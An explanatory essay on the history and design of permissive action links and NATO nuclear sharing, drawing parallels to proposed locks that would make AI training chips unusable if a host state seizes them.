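# Permissive action links and NATO nuclear sharing as precedents for AI chips that resist seizure

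## Weapons and chips on another state's soil: the background

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs to weapons in allied countries after an order by President Kennedy in 1962, partly because officials feared that a host government or its soldiers might seize the weapons. A similar worry now applies to the specialized chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI). A government can seize a large stock of chips located in its country, and researchers have begun to design locks that would make seized chips unusable. In both cases, an owner state owns the weapons or controls the chips and wants to deny their use to others, while a host state has them on its territory. The nuclear arrangement has been in use for more than sixty years, while the chip locks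 are mostly proposals.

### NATO nuclear sharing

Under nuclear sharing, the United States stores nuclear weapons in other countries of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), in some cases for delivery by allied aircraft. Today all of these weapons are B61-12s, tail-guided bombs that fighter aircraft can drop.

The newest public estimates come from researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-governmental group that tracks nuclear arsenals. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 100 bombs were at European bases as of February 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives a range of 100 to 120 for January, at six or seven air bases in five or six countries. These numbers are unofficial, and the FAS team pieces them together from budget papers, satellite images, press reports and private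 talks with officials. FAS had estimated 3,708 warheads for the whole US stockpile, close to the government's own figure of 3,748 for September 2023. That comparison checks only the total, and the European number could be off by a wider margin.

The US nuclear weapons now in Europe, whatever their exact number, are what remains of a much larger stockpile. Andreasen, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Safe, Secure, and Credible NATO Nuclear Posture*, put the peak at about 7,300 weapons in 1971. Kristensen (2005), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, still counted 480.

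| Host state | Base | Whose aircraft would carry the bombs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium | Kleine Brogel | Belgian |
| Germany | Büchel | German |
| Italy | Ghedi | Italian |
| Italy | Aviano | US |
| Netherlands | Volkel | Dutch |
| Turkey | Incirlik | No resident nuclear aircraft; Turkish aircraft have a contingency role |
| United Kingdom (bombs possibly present) | Lakenheath | US |

Turkey is unusual among the established hosts. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) classed it as a country that hosts nuclear weapons without operating nuclear forces, while Kristensen and Korda listed it, with Greece, as a participant "on a contingency basis". Andreasen and colleagues called the extent of its role unclear.

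The number of host states is given as "five or six" because Britain seems, for now, only a possible host. In June 2026 The Aviationist's *Discussions Ongoing to Expand US Nuclear Presence Europe* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, counted it among six hosts, and the Substack writer walberque accepted that list in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear*. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is more careful. Its *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* describes years of evidence that the base was preparing for bombs, but also budget documents that leave it doubtful whether the necessary work is complete. Its *Global Risk* reports that satellite images showed a security fence going up around ten aircraft shelters, although a budget document had indicated 22. Another budget document put the end of that project in October 2029.

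The list may grow. Britain plans to buy twelve F-35A fighters and give its air force a nuclear role from the early 2030s, and The Aviationist reported talks, particularly with Poland and the Baltic states, about a wider US nuclear presence.

The United States owns all of these bombs, and the US Air Force guards them. The guards at Kleine Brogel, Büchel, Ghedi and Volkel belong to munitions support squadrons, small American units on airfields that the host countries' air forces run. Kristensen's 2005 tables list 125 to 150 people in each squadron and eleven underground vaults at each of the four bases, with room for up to four bombs in each vault. The host supplies the aircraft and the pilots. The United States keeps the codes, and an allied air force may use the bombs assigned to it only after the US president has released them to NATO.

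### Custody and the ability to use

Custody is legal and physical possession of a weapon. Nuclear sharing deliberately separates custody from the ability to use the weapon. At Kleine Brogel, the Americans have custody of the bombs, but only the Belgians have aircraft to drop them. Neither group can arm a bomb without a code that comes from outside the base.

The procedure for bringing the pieces together runs along two chains of command, which the US Department of Defense (DoD), in *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), laid out in a manual for its own forces:

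1. NATO commanders send the order for the mission to the allied unit that will fly it.
2. US commanders send a separate order to the American custodial unit, which authorizes it to transfer the weapon and release it for use.
3. When a valid order has arrived through both channels, the custodial unit hands the weapon to the allied unit.
4. The custodial unit keeps custody until the release order arrives. Normally transfer and release come together, so the handover and the permission to use the bomb are nearly one event.

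The same rules apply in peacetime, at high readiness and in war. The manual is thirty years old and details may have changed, but Kristensen and Korda still describe the bombs as in US Air Force custody, even those an ally would deliver.

A host government that overran the vaults would possess the weapons at once. It would also have suitable aircraft at four of these bases, and pilots who had practised the mission. It would still have to make the weapons work, despite any controls the owner state had built into them.

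### Use control as a set of layers

DoD uses the term "use control" for the measures that permit authorized use of a nuclear weapon and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. These aims conflict. A bomb locked in a vault that nobody could open would be very safe from seizure but useless as a deterrent, so every layer of control has to open promptly on a genuine order.

Fences, cameras and armed guards form the outer layers of security at a European base, and the vault is the next layer in. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* describes bombs on racks in underground vaults, inside hardened aircraft shelters, within a perimeter for which US forces are responsible. The bombs' size adds modest protection, since they are reportedly about twelve feet long and hard to move without the proper equipment.

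The next group of measures sits in the warhead. DoD lists three:

- the PAL, whose circuits stay closed to anyone without the code;
- command disable, by which authorized custodians can deliberately make the weapon unusable;
- active protection, which may detect tampering and respond by disabling critical parts of the warhead. The general name for such a function, in weapons or chips, is tamper response.

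Some codes lock the delivery system rather than the warhead. US intercontinental missiles, for example, need a code before launch. Crews can also remove a critical component and store it elsewhere until they are ordered to use the weapon.

The coded lock is therefore one of several layers of protection. Guards can shoot back, call for help and decide to disable a weapon, but a large enough force can kill or capture them. The lock can only resist unauthorized use, but it keeps doing so after the guards are gone. Anyone who proposes a lock for chips has to ask which of the other layers would exist around it.

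### AI accelerators and pooled compute

An AI accelerator is a chip built to perform many of a neural network's calculations at once, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia, the leading designer, sells the best-known accelerators, and its H100 became a common unit for measuring computing capacity. In training, a developer repeatedly feeds data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well.

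One chip is of little use for this because the work takes so much arithmetic. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a single chip would need about 10¹¹ seconds, or 3,200 years, to reach that threshold. At constant peak speed, 100,000 chips would need 10⁶ seconds, or less than twelve days. Real runs take longer because the chips average well below their peak speed.

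That number of chips was already realistic in 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer used, and noted that the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. The chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, which is a strong reason to put them close together. Training capacity therefore tends to be concentrated in large buildings full of expensive equipment. Inspectors can find these buildings and guards can surround them, but soldiers sent to seize the chips can do both too.

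O'Gara and colleagues see this as an opening for regulation. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad, while a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. A few firms also dominate the supply chain: Nvidia in design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC in manufacturing, and the Dutch firm ASML in a key part of the machinery. These firms are based in the United States and countries friendly to it, which gives the US government some control over chips it has never owned. "Owner state" therefore has a looser meaning for chips than for bombs.

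One reason states might put such a stock of chips in another country is to carry out a treaty that limits the training of powerful AI systems. Rival states that sign such a treaty will suspect each other of cheating, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that suspicion alone can push all sides to race, because whoever keeps the rules fears falling behind. The parties could reduce this suspicion by moving their large chips to a few declared sites, where inspectors from every side can count them and check how they are being used. If one rival hosts the sites, however, it can seize the others' chips. If a third country hosts them, the rivals have to trust that country or find a way to depend less on its trustworthiness.

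The other route is trade, which needs no treaty. A company builds a data centre where electricity, land and investment are easy to get, and fills it with imported accelerators. The exporting government may worry about where the chips end up. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable reports of a chip's location could let firms keep selling to countries that export controls might otherwise cut off. If they are right, better control over exported chips would put more of them within reach of host governments.

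Custody and use are harder to separate for chips than for bombs at an air base. A bomb sits idle until its use is ordered, but a chip is useful only while it runs, and local staff often operate it. To withhold the ability to use the chip, the owner state needs something like an expiring licence, a signed permission that lets the chip run for a limited time or amount of work and then has to be renewed.

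### Three kinds of seizure

Seizure means taking the weapons or chips by force or decree. Unlike theft, it gives the taker control of the site. A thief has to move a heavy bomb or many truckloads of servers out of reach, but someone who controls the site can work on the locks there.

In peacetime, the host government is the party most able to seize weapons or chips on its soil. It controls the roads, the power supply and the airspace, it can surround a squadron of 150 people with an army, and its scientists can work on the locks for as long as it stays in power. It may not need soldiers to seize chips, because a law or an emergency order can transfer a data centre to a state company overnight while the local engineers stay in their jobs. The main restraint on such a government is the risk of ending an alliance, facing sanctions and perhaps going to war with the owner state.

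A faction in a coup is weaker in almost every respect. It may hold a base for a few hours or days without holding the country, it is unlikely to be able to use a weapons laboratory, and the legitimate government may be fighting on the owner state's side. Its one advantage is access, because officers who already serve at the base know the routines and may command some of the guards.

An outside invader has a state's resources and no alliance with the owner state to lose. But invasions usually give some warning, and the host and owner are likely to be on the same side, so they can move or destroy the weapons or chips before the front arrives. If the invader captures them first, it can ship them home and study them in safety.

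### Denial or delay

An owner state can use locks to permanently prevent whoever seizes a weapon or chip from using it, or only to delay its use until the owner can respond. Official descriptions of US use control lean towards delay. DoD writes that PALs delay deliberate unauthorized acts, and the Congressional Research Service explains that the storage and use-control features delay an intruder while security forces defeat the threat and restore control.

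A lock provides enough delay if bypassing it takes the seizer longer than the owner needs to retake, remove or destroy what was seized. Against a faction in a coup, the owner may need only hours or days, and a fairly ordinary lock can be enough. Against an invader, the time needed depends on the war. Against an allied government that has seized the site by decree, the owner state may never be willing to attack. In that case no finite delay is enough by itself, and the owner needs denial, or some means of pressure that works while the lock still holds.

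A lock that only delays use protects chips somewhat better than it protects nuclear weapons, because accelerators lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones appear, while a bomb's plutonium does not become obsolete. If the lock holds for those few years, it comes close to denying the chips to whoever seized them.

Denial, unlike delay, can permanently destroy a weapon or chip by mistake, because of a false alarm, a faulty sensor or a panicked custodian. The owner then bears the loss, along with a host that may have done nothing wrong. Complete denial is also hard to achieve. Disabling a warhead's critical parts stops it from working but leaves the seizer with the nuclear material, which a state with good laboratories might eventually use to build a new weapon.

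## Alert aircraft, Jupiter missiles and Kennedy's order of 1962

The United States began equipping and training its NATO allies for nuclear war in the late 1950s. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the US had formal custody of the weapons, but actual control was sometimes ambiguous until the Kennedy administration began to tighten it.

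### Loaded aircraft and two-key missiles

American control over the bombs was weakest when they were loaded on allied alert aircraft. NATO commanders feared that a Soviet attack would catch their aircraft on the ground, so they kept part of each allied strike squadron, normally four aircraft, on quick-reaction alert. These aircraft carried live American bombs and stood ready to take off at the first warning, with an allied pilot in the cockpit. The bombs had no coded locks, and a rule that American custodians hand over a bomb only in wartime gave little protection because the bombs were already on the aircraft.

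The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey raised the same worry with a longer-range weapon. Turkey agreed in October 1959 to take fifteen of them. The host country had the missiles, while the United States had custody of the warheads. In principle, NATO's supreme commander would decide on a launch from Turkey, with the consent of the US and Turkish governments. The safeguard at the site was two-key control. An American officer and a host-country officer each held a key, and the crew could fire a missile with a live warhead only if both used their keys.

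Two keys stop either officer from acting alone as long as both are free to refuse. They protect much less once one side has taken the site by force, because soldiers can take a captured officer's key. A code that the officer has never known is safer, because his captors cannot get it from him.

Some State Department officials had seen the danger before the missiles arrived. In 1959 Henry Owen, of the department's planning staff, warned that the United States could not easily withdraw the Jupiters if an irresponsible government came to power in Turkey, and that the Turks might start a general war by firing them in haste or error. In 1961 Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles asked the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, to ensure that Turkey could never use the missiles without American cooperation. According to the National Security Archive, McNamara replied that the Pentagon was introducing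 "the best feasible methods of control" and had set up a group to improve them.

### The committee's tour

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a statutory duty to oversee nuclear weapons. In November and December 1960, five of its members, led by Chet Holifield, inspected more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, to see how the NATO arrangements worked. In a letter to Kennedy in February 1961, Holifield warned of the risk of unauthorized use under what he called a "fictional" system of custody (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961).

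The best-known story from the tour involves Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who advised the committee. At airfields in Germany and Turkey, the visitors found aircraft on the runway with nuclear bombs loaded and a local pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The visitors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, either on a whim or on orders from the German command. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

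Agnew's advice made sense because another pilot could replace a dead one, while a well-placed bullet might make the bomb unusable by anyone. The story comes from later accounts and its details are hazy, but it fits what Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in September 1962. According to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), Holifield said that for practical purposes the United States had given custody to friendly nations and kept only "token custody" for itself.

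Holifield thought this might be illegal. The Atomic Energy Act required the United States to keep possession of its nuclear weapons and restricted their transfer. It did not mention "custody," the word officials had been using for the arrangement, and Holifield argued that allies already had actual possession in some cases. He conceded that the United States had a fair argument for missiles whose warheads American troops held separately, but found it harder to defend the alert aircraft. Most members of Congress believed that the executive was following the law as they had written it, and he did not want his committee to help mislead them. He thought Congress should change the Act if military needs had changed.

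The Eisenhower administration had resisted such an amendment, arguing in December 1960 that a law on "joint possession" would limit American freedom of action. Kennedy shared at least some of the committee's doubt. The National Security Archive reports that he wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law".

In September 1962, Holifield told Lemnitzer that a recent inspection had found much better security, and that the services were paying more attention to the background and emotional stability of the Americans they chose as custodians. But each aircraft was still guarded by a single sentry who could not fly it or easily stop it.

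### Turkey after the coup of 1960

Turkish officers had overthrown their government in 1960, a few months before the committee's tour. In talks with State Department officials that winter, the committee's staff said that the leaders of an army coup in an unstable country might seize one or more poorly protected weapons and use them to threaten rival forces or the government, which they called "a real threat in Turkey". They were also troubled by a Turkish general who had complained at a cocktail party that NATO was merely defensive and ought to launch a preemptive war.

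More alarmingly, the staff also said the situation during the coup had been so unstable that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had twice almost ordered the evacuation of all the weapons. Norstad denied this when he saw the record of the conversation. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his account, the committee had asked what precautions the military took during the coup and learned that officers had reviewed the routine evacuation plans to make sure they were up to date. Norstad said he had not even known of this review at the time.

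Norstad's account is more direct, because the staff were passing on what they had heard. But he had a reason to play the matter down, since the committee was trying to tighten control over weapons under his command. In both accounts, evacuation plans existed and somebody checked them during the coup. So the record supports real concern about the weapons in Turkey, but it is weak evidence that anyone came close to moving them.

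Because of these worries, the committee wanted American vehicles at the sites, so that custodians could remove warheads without asking the host for transport. It also wanted separate American means of destroying the warheads, and new ways of arming and disarming weapons that would make misuse harder. It opposed building the Jupiter sites in Turkey and preferred Polaris missiles carried on submarines.

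Agnew made that last proposal during the tour. He suggested putting an electronic device in the weapon, with a master control in American hands, to protect against seizure or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". A member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built US nuclear weapons, had travelled with the group, and the AEC's laboratories started work on the idea soon after the group returned.

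### The halt in deliveries

The proposal met resistance in the Pentagon. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a National Security Archive posting reprinted by OpEdNews, summarises State Department and Pentagon papers that show the disagreement in July 1961. Marvin Stern, a defence research official, proposed mechanical and electronic "interlocks", though he thought the electronic kind was years away. The Joint Chiefs concluded that the existing arrangements were satisfactory and needed no change.

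John Pender, a State Department lawyer, read both papers. The general tone of the Chiefs' paper troubled him because it left him feeling that units in the field would use their weapons as they saw fit, without waiting for the president. Stern did not wholly persuade him either. Pender thought an interlock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon or getting unauthorized access to it, so it might not settle the legal dispute with Congress. But it would probably remove the main motive for seizure. How far it did so would depend on how hard the device was to bypass, which he left the engineers to judge.

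A crisis over Berlin made the problem more pressing that summer. At the end of August Kennedy asked for urgent attention to the control of nuclear weapons in Europe, and General Earle Partridge's task force studied the question. Partridge found the safeguards on weapons under US control adequate, but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allied forces. He also wanted the Defense Department and the AEC to give priority to "permissive links", as officials then called PALs. In October Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the president that the task force had not concentrated on weapons security and that the Pentagon should study it further.

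Meanwhile Kennedy had stopped most new deliveries of weapons to Europe. About 500 warheads had arrived before he took office in January 1961, and no substantial number followed over the next year. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, held up the deliveries until plans for the locks were under way.

Kennedy let warhead deployments to allied forces resume in the spring of 1962. The minutes of the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), held on 1 May, record a plan to send about 1,000 more warheads: 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for battlefield weapons and 480 for air defence. That would bring the allied total to roughly 1,580 by July. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, explained that the United States had sold its allies the aircraft and missiles and could hardly refuse the warheads now,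 though he admitted that this was putting the cart before the horse.

Kennedy's conditions were that the Jupiters would get locks first and that Turkish strike aircraft would get no nuclear weapons for the time being. But when Holifield asked about the sequence, Gilpatric told him that the warheads would go out before the locks were installed. A plan for locks was therefore enough to restart the deliveries. Senator Henry Jackson thought this looked more like proliferation than dispersal.

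The locks also made it easier for the military to disperse its weapons. In a crisis, commanders want to spread weapons over many sites so that the enemy cannot destroy or capture them together. But dispersal puts more weapons near allied troops, with fewer guards around each, so it is hard to approve without some other form of control. If a weapon needs a code from higher headquarters, a commander can move it forward without giving the people around it the power to use it. This freedom eventually helped to persuade an officer corps that had long disliked the locks.

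### Wiesner's four objectives

At Kennedy's request his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, examined how quickly locks could go into the weapons already overseas, and what they would cost. He consulted the AEC and the Defense Department and replied on 29 May 1962. His memorandum, which is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), begins with the purpose of a lock and lists four possible objectives in order of technical difficulty:

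1. Protect the weapons against a single psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in times of high tension or combat.
4. Make sure that nobody could use the weapons after an organized group or a foreign power had seized them by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures already gave at least some protection against a disturbed individual. But he wrote that fully preventing anyone who seized a weapon from using it would require further work on weapons that would destroy themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. The available equipment had no such tamper response.

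He therefore started with the best equipment that the AEC could produce quickly and asked how useful it would be, rather than designing a programme to meet any one objective. For most bombs and longer-range missiles, this equipment was an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take it would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, a removable part that the weapon needed to work. The plugs for these bombs, for short-range missiles and for 8-inch shells would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no specific device for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon that troops might carry close to the front.

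He judged that this equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against disturbed individuals and would certainly deter unauthorized use by troops who held the weapons in a crisis. He made no similar claim about a foreign power with time to work on a captured weapon. He left the legal question out of his review.

The 1962 programme therefore does not prove that a lock can defeat a hostile government, though these locks would have hindered a faction that held a base for a night. Wiesner recommended an aggressive research programme on self-destruction for the longer term.

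### Five options and the choice of the widest

The AEC costed five versions of a crash programme. They differed mainly in whose weapons would get locks.

| Option | Weapons covered | Estimated completion | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
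| III | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, including those British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Everything in III, plus US weapons committed and dispersed to NATO, except those on US delivery systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Everything in IV, plus the US weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

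Locks for every allied force would have cost $10.2 million. Including US forces more than doubled the cost and added eight months. Wiesner still called the cost relatively small and told Kennedy he could choose on policy grounds alone.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose Option V. In National Security Action Memorandum 160, he committed the government to buying suitable devices for all current and future nuclear weapons in NATO commands, "for both non-U S and U S forces". He ordered McNamara to submit an installation schedule after consulting Rusk on the political problems, and asked the AEC for urgent research into more advanced devices.

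The order does not give Kennedy's reasons, but the surrounding papers suggest two. One is that a lock reserved for allied weapons would not have guarded against unauthorized use by Americans, which Wiesner had listed as a danger alongside misuse by allies. The other is diplomatic, since officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon had been arguing for uniform treatment of NATO forces, as Holifield complained in the session with Lemnitzer. Washington had also taken two-stage weapons (thermonuclear weapons, in which one explosion sets off another) off American alert aircraft when it decided to keep them away from allied ones.

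Bundy had defended the idea in May, though he conceded that parity was not an absolute principle. Requiring locks only for allies would have shown open distrust of governments whose troops were supposed to fight beside the Americans. A rule for everyone let the White House present the locks as good practice for any nuclear weapon. This explanation is an inference, but it fits Kennedy's instruction to consult Rusk.

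The committee that had first promoted the locks disliked the result. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". He wanted locks where foreign troops might get hold of a weapon, and saw little use for them on American ships or in places where Americans had complete control. He also rejected the argument for uniformity, saying that NATO had never given every member the same equipment and that Congress had written the law so that it could judge each agreement on its merits. The committee also worried that the government would put locks into every weapons system before anyone had experience operating them.

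### The military's objections

The most basic worry about the locks was that they might make a weapon fail on a genuine order. The AEC proposed to install them quickly, though the hardware was still in development. Wiesner replied that the equipment and its installation were simple, and he believed there was now general agreement that the locks would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. Lemnitzer was less sure in September, when he warned the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a device "hurried through" could in effect disarm American commanders.

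A second worry was that a lock would delay take-off. NATO kept quick-reaction aircraft because it expected very little warning of an attack. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the numbers that opened the lock. If circumstances demanded it, the government could give them to the American custodian at the base, and the weapons would be as ready as before.

If the custodian knows the number, the lock still stops a pilot who acts alone, but an armed group can capture the custodian and force him to reveal it. Commanders would also be most likely to ask for the numbers during high tension, when Wiesner thought the danger of unauthorized use was greatest. The protection therefore depended on someone in authority refusing to release the numbers early.

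The hardest problem was communications, which Lemnitzer expected to be tenuous in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the unlocking numbers, American troops might have working weapons they could not use. Holifield knew the links were fragile, because the committee had found that staff at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Lemnitzer told him that improvements would be working by the end of the year.

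Wiesner had argued in May that headquarters could send the unlocking number wherever it could send an order to fire. If the president was to control these weapons at all, the troops had to receive that order anyway, so the lock would add only a short number to the message. Using different numbers for different weapons, however, could make the system much more complicated.

The technical argument reflected a disagreement about what troops should do when they lost contact with their superiors. Wiesner thought they should not fire, so a lock would not stop them from doing anything legitimate. Lemnitzer wanted field commanders to keep enough flexibility to fight on. Better hardware could not settle this, because a cut-off American commander can open a lock only if its combination is kept somewhere near him. Lemnitzer did accept that locks could be useful in certain areas. He most firmly opposed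 them on weapons to which only Americans had access.

Kennedy's order stood, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority for government resources. Installation still fell far behind Wiesner's dates, and in 1974 a later Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons had no PAL.

### The Jupiters in October 1962

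The Jupiters did not yet have their locks when the Cuban missile crisis began, although the White House had given them first priority. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC chairman, had told the committee in May that installation could start that summer and finish by the end of the year or the following autumn. In October Kennedy therefore had to control the missiles in Italy and Turkey through orders to the people stationed with them.

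Kennedy feared that the Jupiter missiles might be fired without his approval. If the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might retaliate against the Jupiter sites, and the crews might mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war. On 20 October he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs send new instructions that nobody was to fire without a direct order from the president, even under attack.

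Two days later, a few hours before he announced the naval blockade of Cuba, Kennedy asked whether this had happened. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* reconstructs the conversation. Nitze replied that the instructions were already in force and that the Chiefs objected to repeating them because a new order would compromise the standing ones. He added that the Chiefs believed a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO required immediate execution of the "EDP". When Kennedy asked what that was, Nitze told him it was the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war".

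Nitze insisted that even this plan needed a presidential order. Kennedy did not want to rely on the Chiefs' word and told him to send the instruction again. Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, Lemnitzer's successor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the NATO commander an urgent message ordering that the Jupiters not be fired without specific authorization from the president. In an attack, nuclear or not, the American custodians were to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried to fire them.

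McNamara described the president's wishes in broader terms when he met the Chiefs that afternoon. In the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 22*, he tells them to make sure the warheads stay under control if the missiles come under attack, and to destroy them if they are "in danger of being taken by our angry allies".

Under Taylor's instructions, custodians would wait for an attempt to fire, while under McNamara's version they would act as soon as seizure threatened. Acting earlier gives them a better chance of success, but the alliance could lose its warheads if they misread a crowd at the gate. The difference may be partly due to how the instructions were recorded. A note-taker wrote down McNamara's words from transcripts in 1976, and the published quotation from Taylor's message omits some words. Both versions show that the White House took seizure by an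 ally seriously enough to plan for it during a confrontation with the Soviet Union.

Kennedy's order also depended heavily on a few custodians. They would have had to recognize what was happening, remain free long enough to act, and then destroy American weapons in front of allied soldiers, perhaps while Soviet bombs were falling. A coded lock, with the code held in Washington, would not have replaced every part of the order. But it would have given the president a barrier that did not depend on the custodians' courage and that applied to the Americans at the site as much as to the Turks and Italians.

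The United States eventually removed the missiles. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, secretly promised the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey in "four or five months". According to the National Security Archive, those in Italy had to go too, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Message 8569 to USCINCEUR* (1963), sent on 8 February, set a target of 1 April for taking the missiles out of service. Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would replace them, the first by 28 March and another by 10 April.

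Replacing the Jupiters with Polaris submarines ended the risk of seizure for this part of the arsenal, because no host government can surround a submarine at sea. American bombs remained in Turkey, however. The Turkish defence minister, Ilhami Sancar, told McNamara that the core of the problem was Turkey's confidence in its ally. McNamara answered that Polaris was clearly the more efficient weapon and did not tell him about the deal with Moscow.

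## How the weapon locks work

Kennedy's order covered every American weapon in NATO commands, from bombs to artillery shells, and no single lock suited them all. Several kinds were in use at once for the next quarter-century, and many were plain combination locks.

The code lengths and categories of permissive action links (PALs) are fairly well known from declassified lists and official manuals, but their internal mechanism is much less clear. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, spent years collecting public information about them and still concluded in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) that he knew nothing definite about how they work.

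### From combination locks to category F

The earliest mechanical locks took a three-digit combination. Later ones took four or five digits (accounts differ), which let two people each hold part of the number. The lock blocked access to something people had to reach before they could use the weapon. The United States put such locks on nuclear land mines, artillery shells and the warheads of some short-range and air-defence missiles. They stayed in use much longer than anyone planned in 1962. Bellovin estimates that half of the locks in service in 1981 were still mechanical.

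Category A was an electromechanical switch for missiles such as the Pershing. The switch was inside the weapon, and the crew unlocked it with a portable electronic unit plugged in from outside. Its code had four digits according to most accounts and five according to a few.

Category B did the same job for bombs, also with four digits, but the crew could enter the code from the cockpit. Staff could also check or change the code and relock the weapon. Later versions added a limited-try feature that blocked further codes after too many wrong ones, until someone reset the switch.

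Category C is the least certain of the series. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists it as a six-digit switch with a single code and a limited number of tries. Most other lists omit it, and it may have been only a late version of category B. Nobody seems to describe a category E.

A Category D switch could hold six different six-digit codes, any of which would unlock the weapon. With several codes in each weapon, a headquarters could unlock one group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked. Other codes were for training, relocking the weapon or disabling it. Engineers designed the switch for Lance, a battlefield missile, and then used it in later B61 bombs and in artillery shells.

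Category F has a twelve-digit code and otherwise resembles category D. Bellovin describes the newest PALs as microprocessor-based, though he thinks they may still contain mechanical parts.

| Lock | Code length | Unlocking codes | After too many wrong codes | Disabling functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | One | No limit reported | None reported |
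| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | One | No limit reported | None reported |
| Category B | 4 digits | One | Later versions lock until reset | None reported |
| Category C | 6 digits | One | Locks | None reported |
| Category D | 6 digits | Six | Locks, or disables the weapon | Disabling by code; tamper response |
| Category F | 12 digits | Several | Locks, or disables the weapon | Disabling by code; tamper response |

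The disagreement in the last two rows matters if a weapon is seized. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lockout in both categories. According to Bellovin, a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes, though other accounts describe that feature only in category F. A technician with the right equipment can presumably reset a switch that only locks, but whoever holds a weapon that has disabled itself needs a factory to repair it.

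### Guessing the code

Stein and Feaver write in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1987 Harvard study, that the two ways to defeat any lock, from a car's ignition to a PAL, are to pick it or to bypass it. Picking a coded switch mostly means guessing the code.

A code of *n* decimal digits has 10ⁿ possible values, so someone who tries *t* different codes against a single random code succeeds with probability *t*/10ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a lock that allows ten tries and to one with no limit. For illustration, it assumes that a person at a keypad tries one code every ten seconds and that a machine tries a thousand a second, though the old electromechanical switches could hardly have kept up with the machine.

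| Code length | Possible codes | Chance of success in ten tries | Time to try every code by hand | Time to try every code by machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 28 hours | 10 seconds |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 116 days | 17 minutes |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 317,000 years | 32 years |

On average the guesser needs half the time shown.

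Suppose rebel officers hold a base for twelve hours and can try 4,320 codes by hand on one weapon. They have a 43 percent chance of opening a four-digit lock that does not limit tries. Adding two digits lowers the chance to 0.4 percent, but limiting the four-digit lock to ten tries lowers it further, to 0.1 percent. With a twelve-digit code, the limit makes no practical difference against someone typing by hand, though it still helps against a fast machine.

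Rebels who capture a whole vault get ten tries on each weapon. If there are twenty bombs with four-digit codes, they have about a 1 in 50 chance of opening at least one. With six-digit codes, the chance is 1 in 5,000. Category D locks make guessing a little easier because any of six codes will open them. Ten tries on one weapon then have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of success, compared with 1 in 100,000 if there is only one code.

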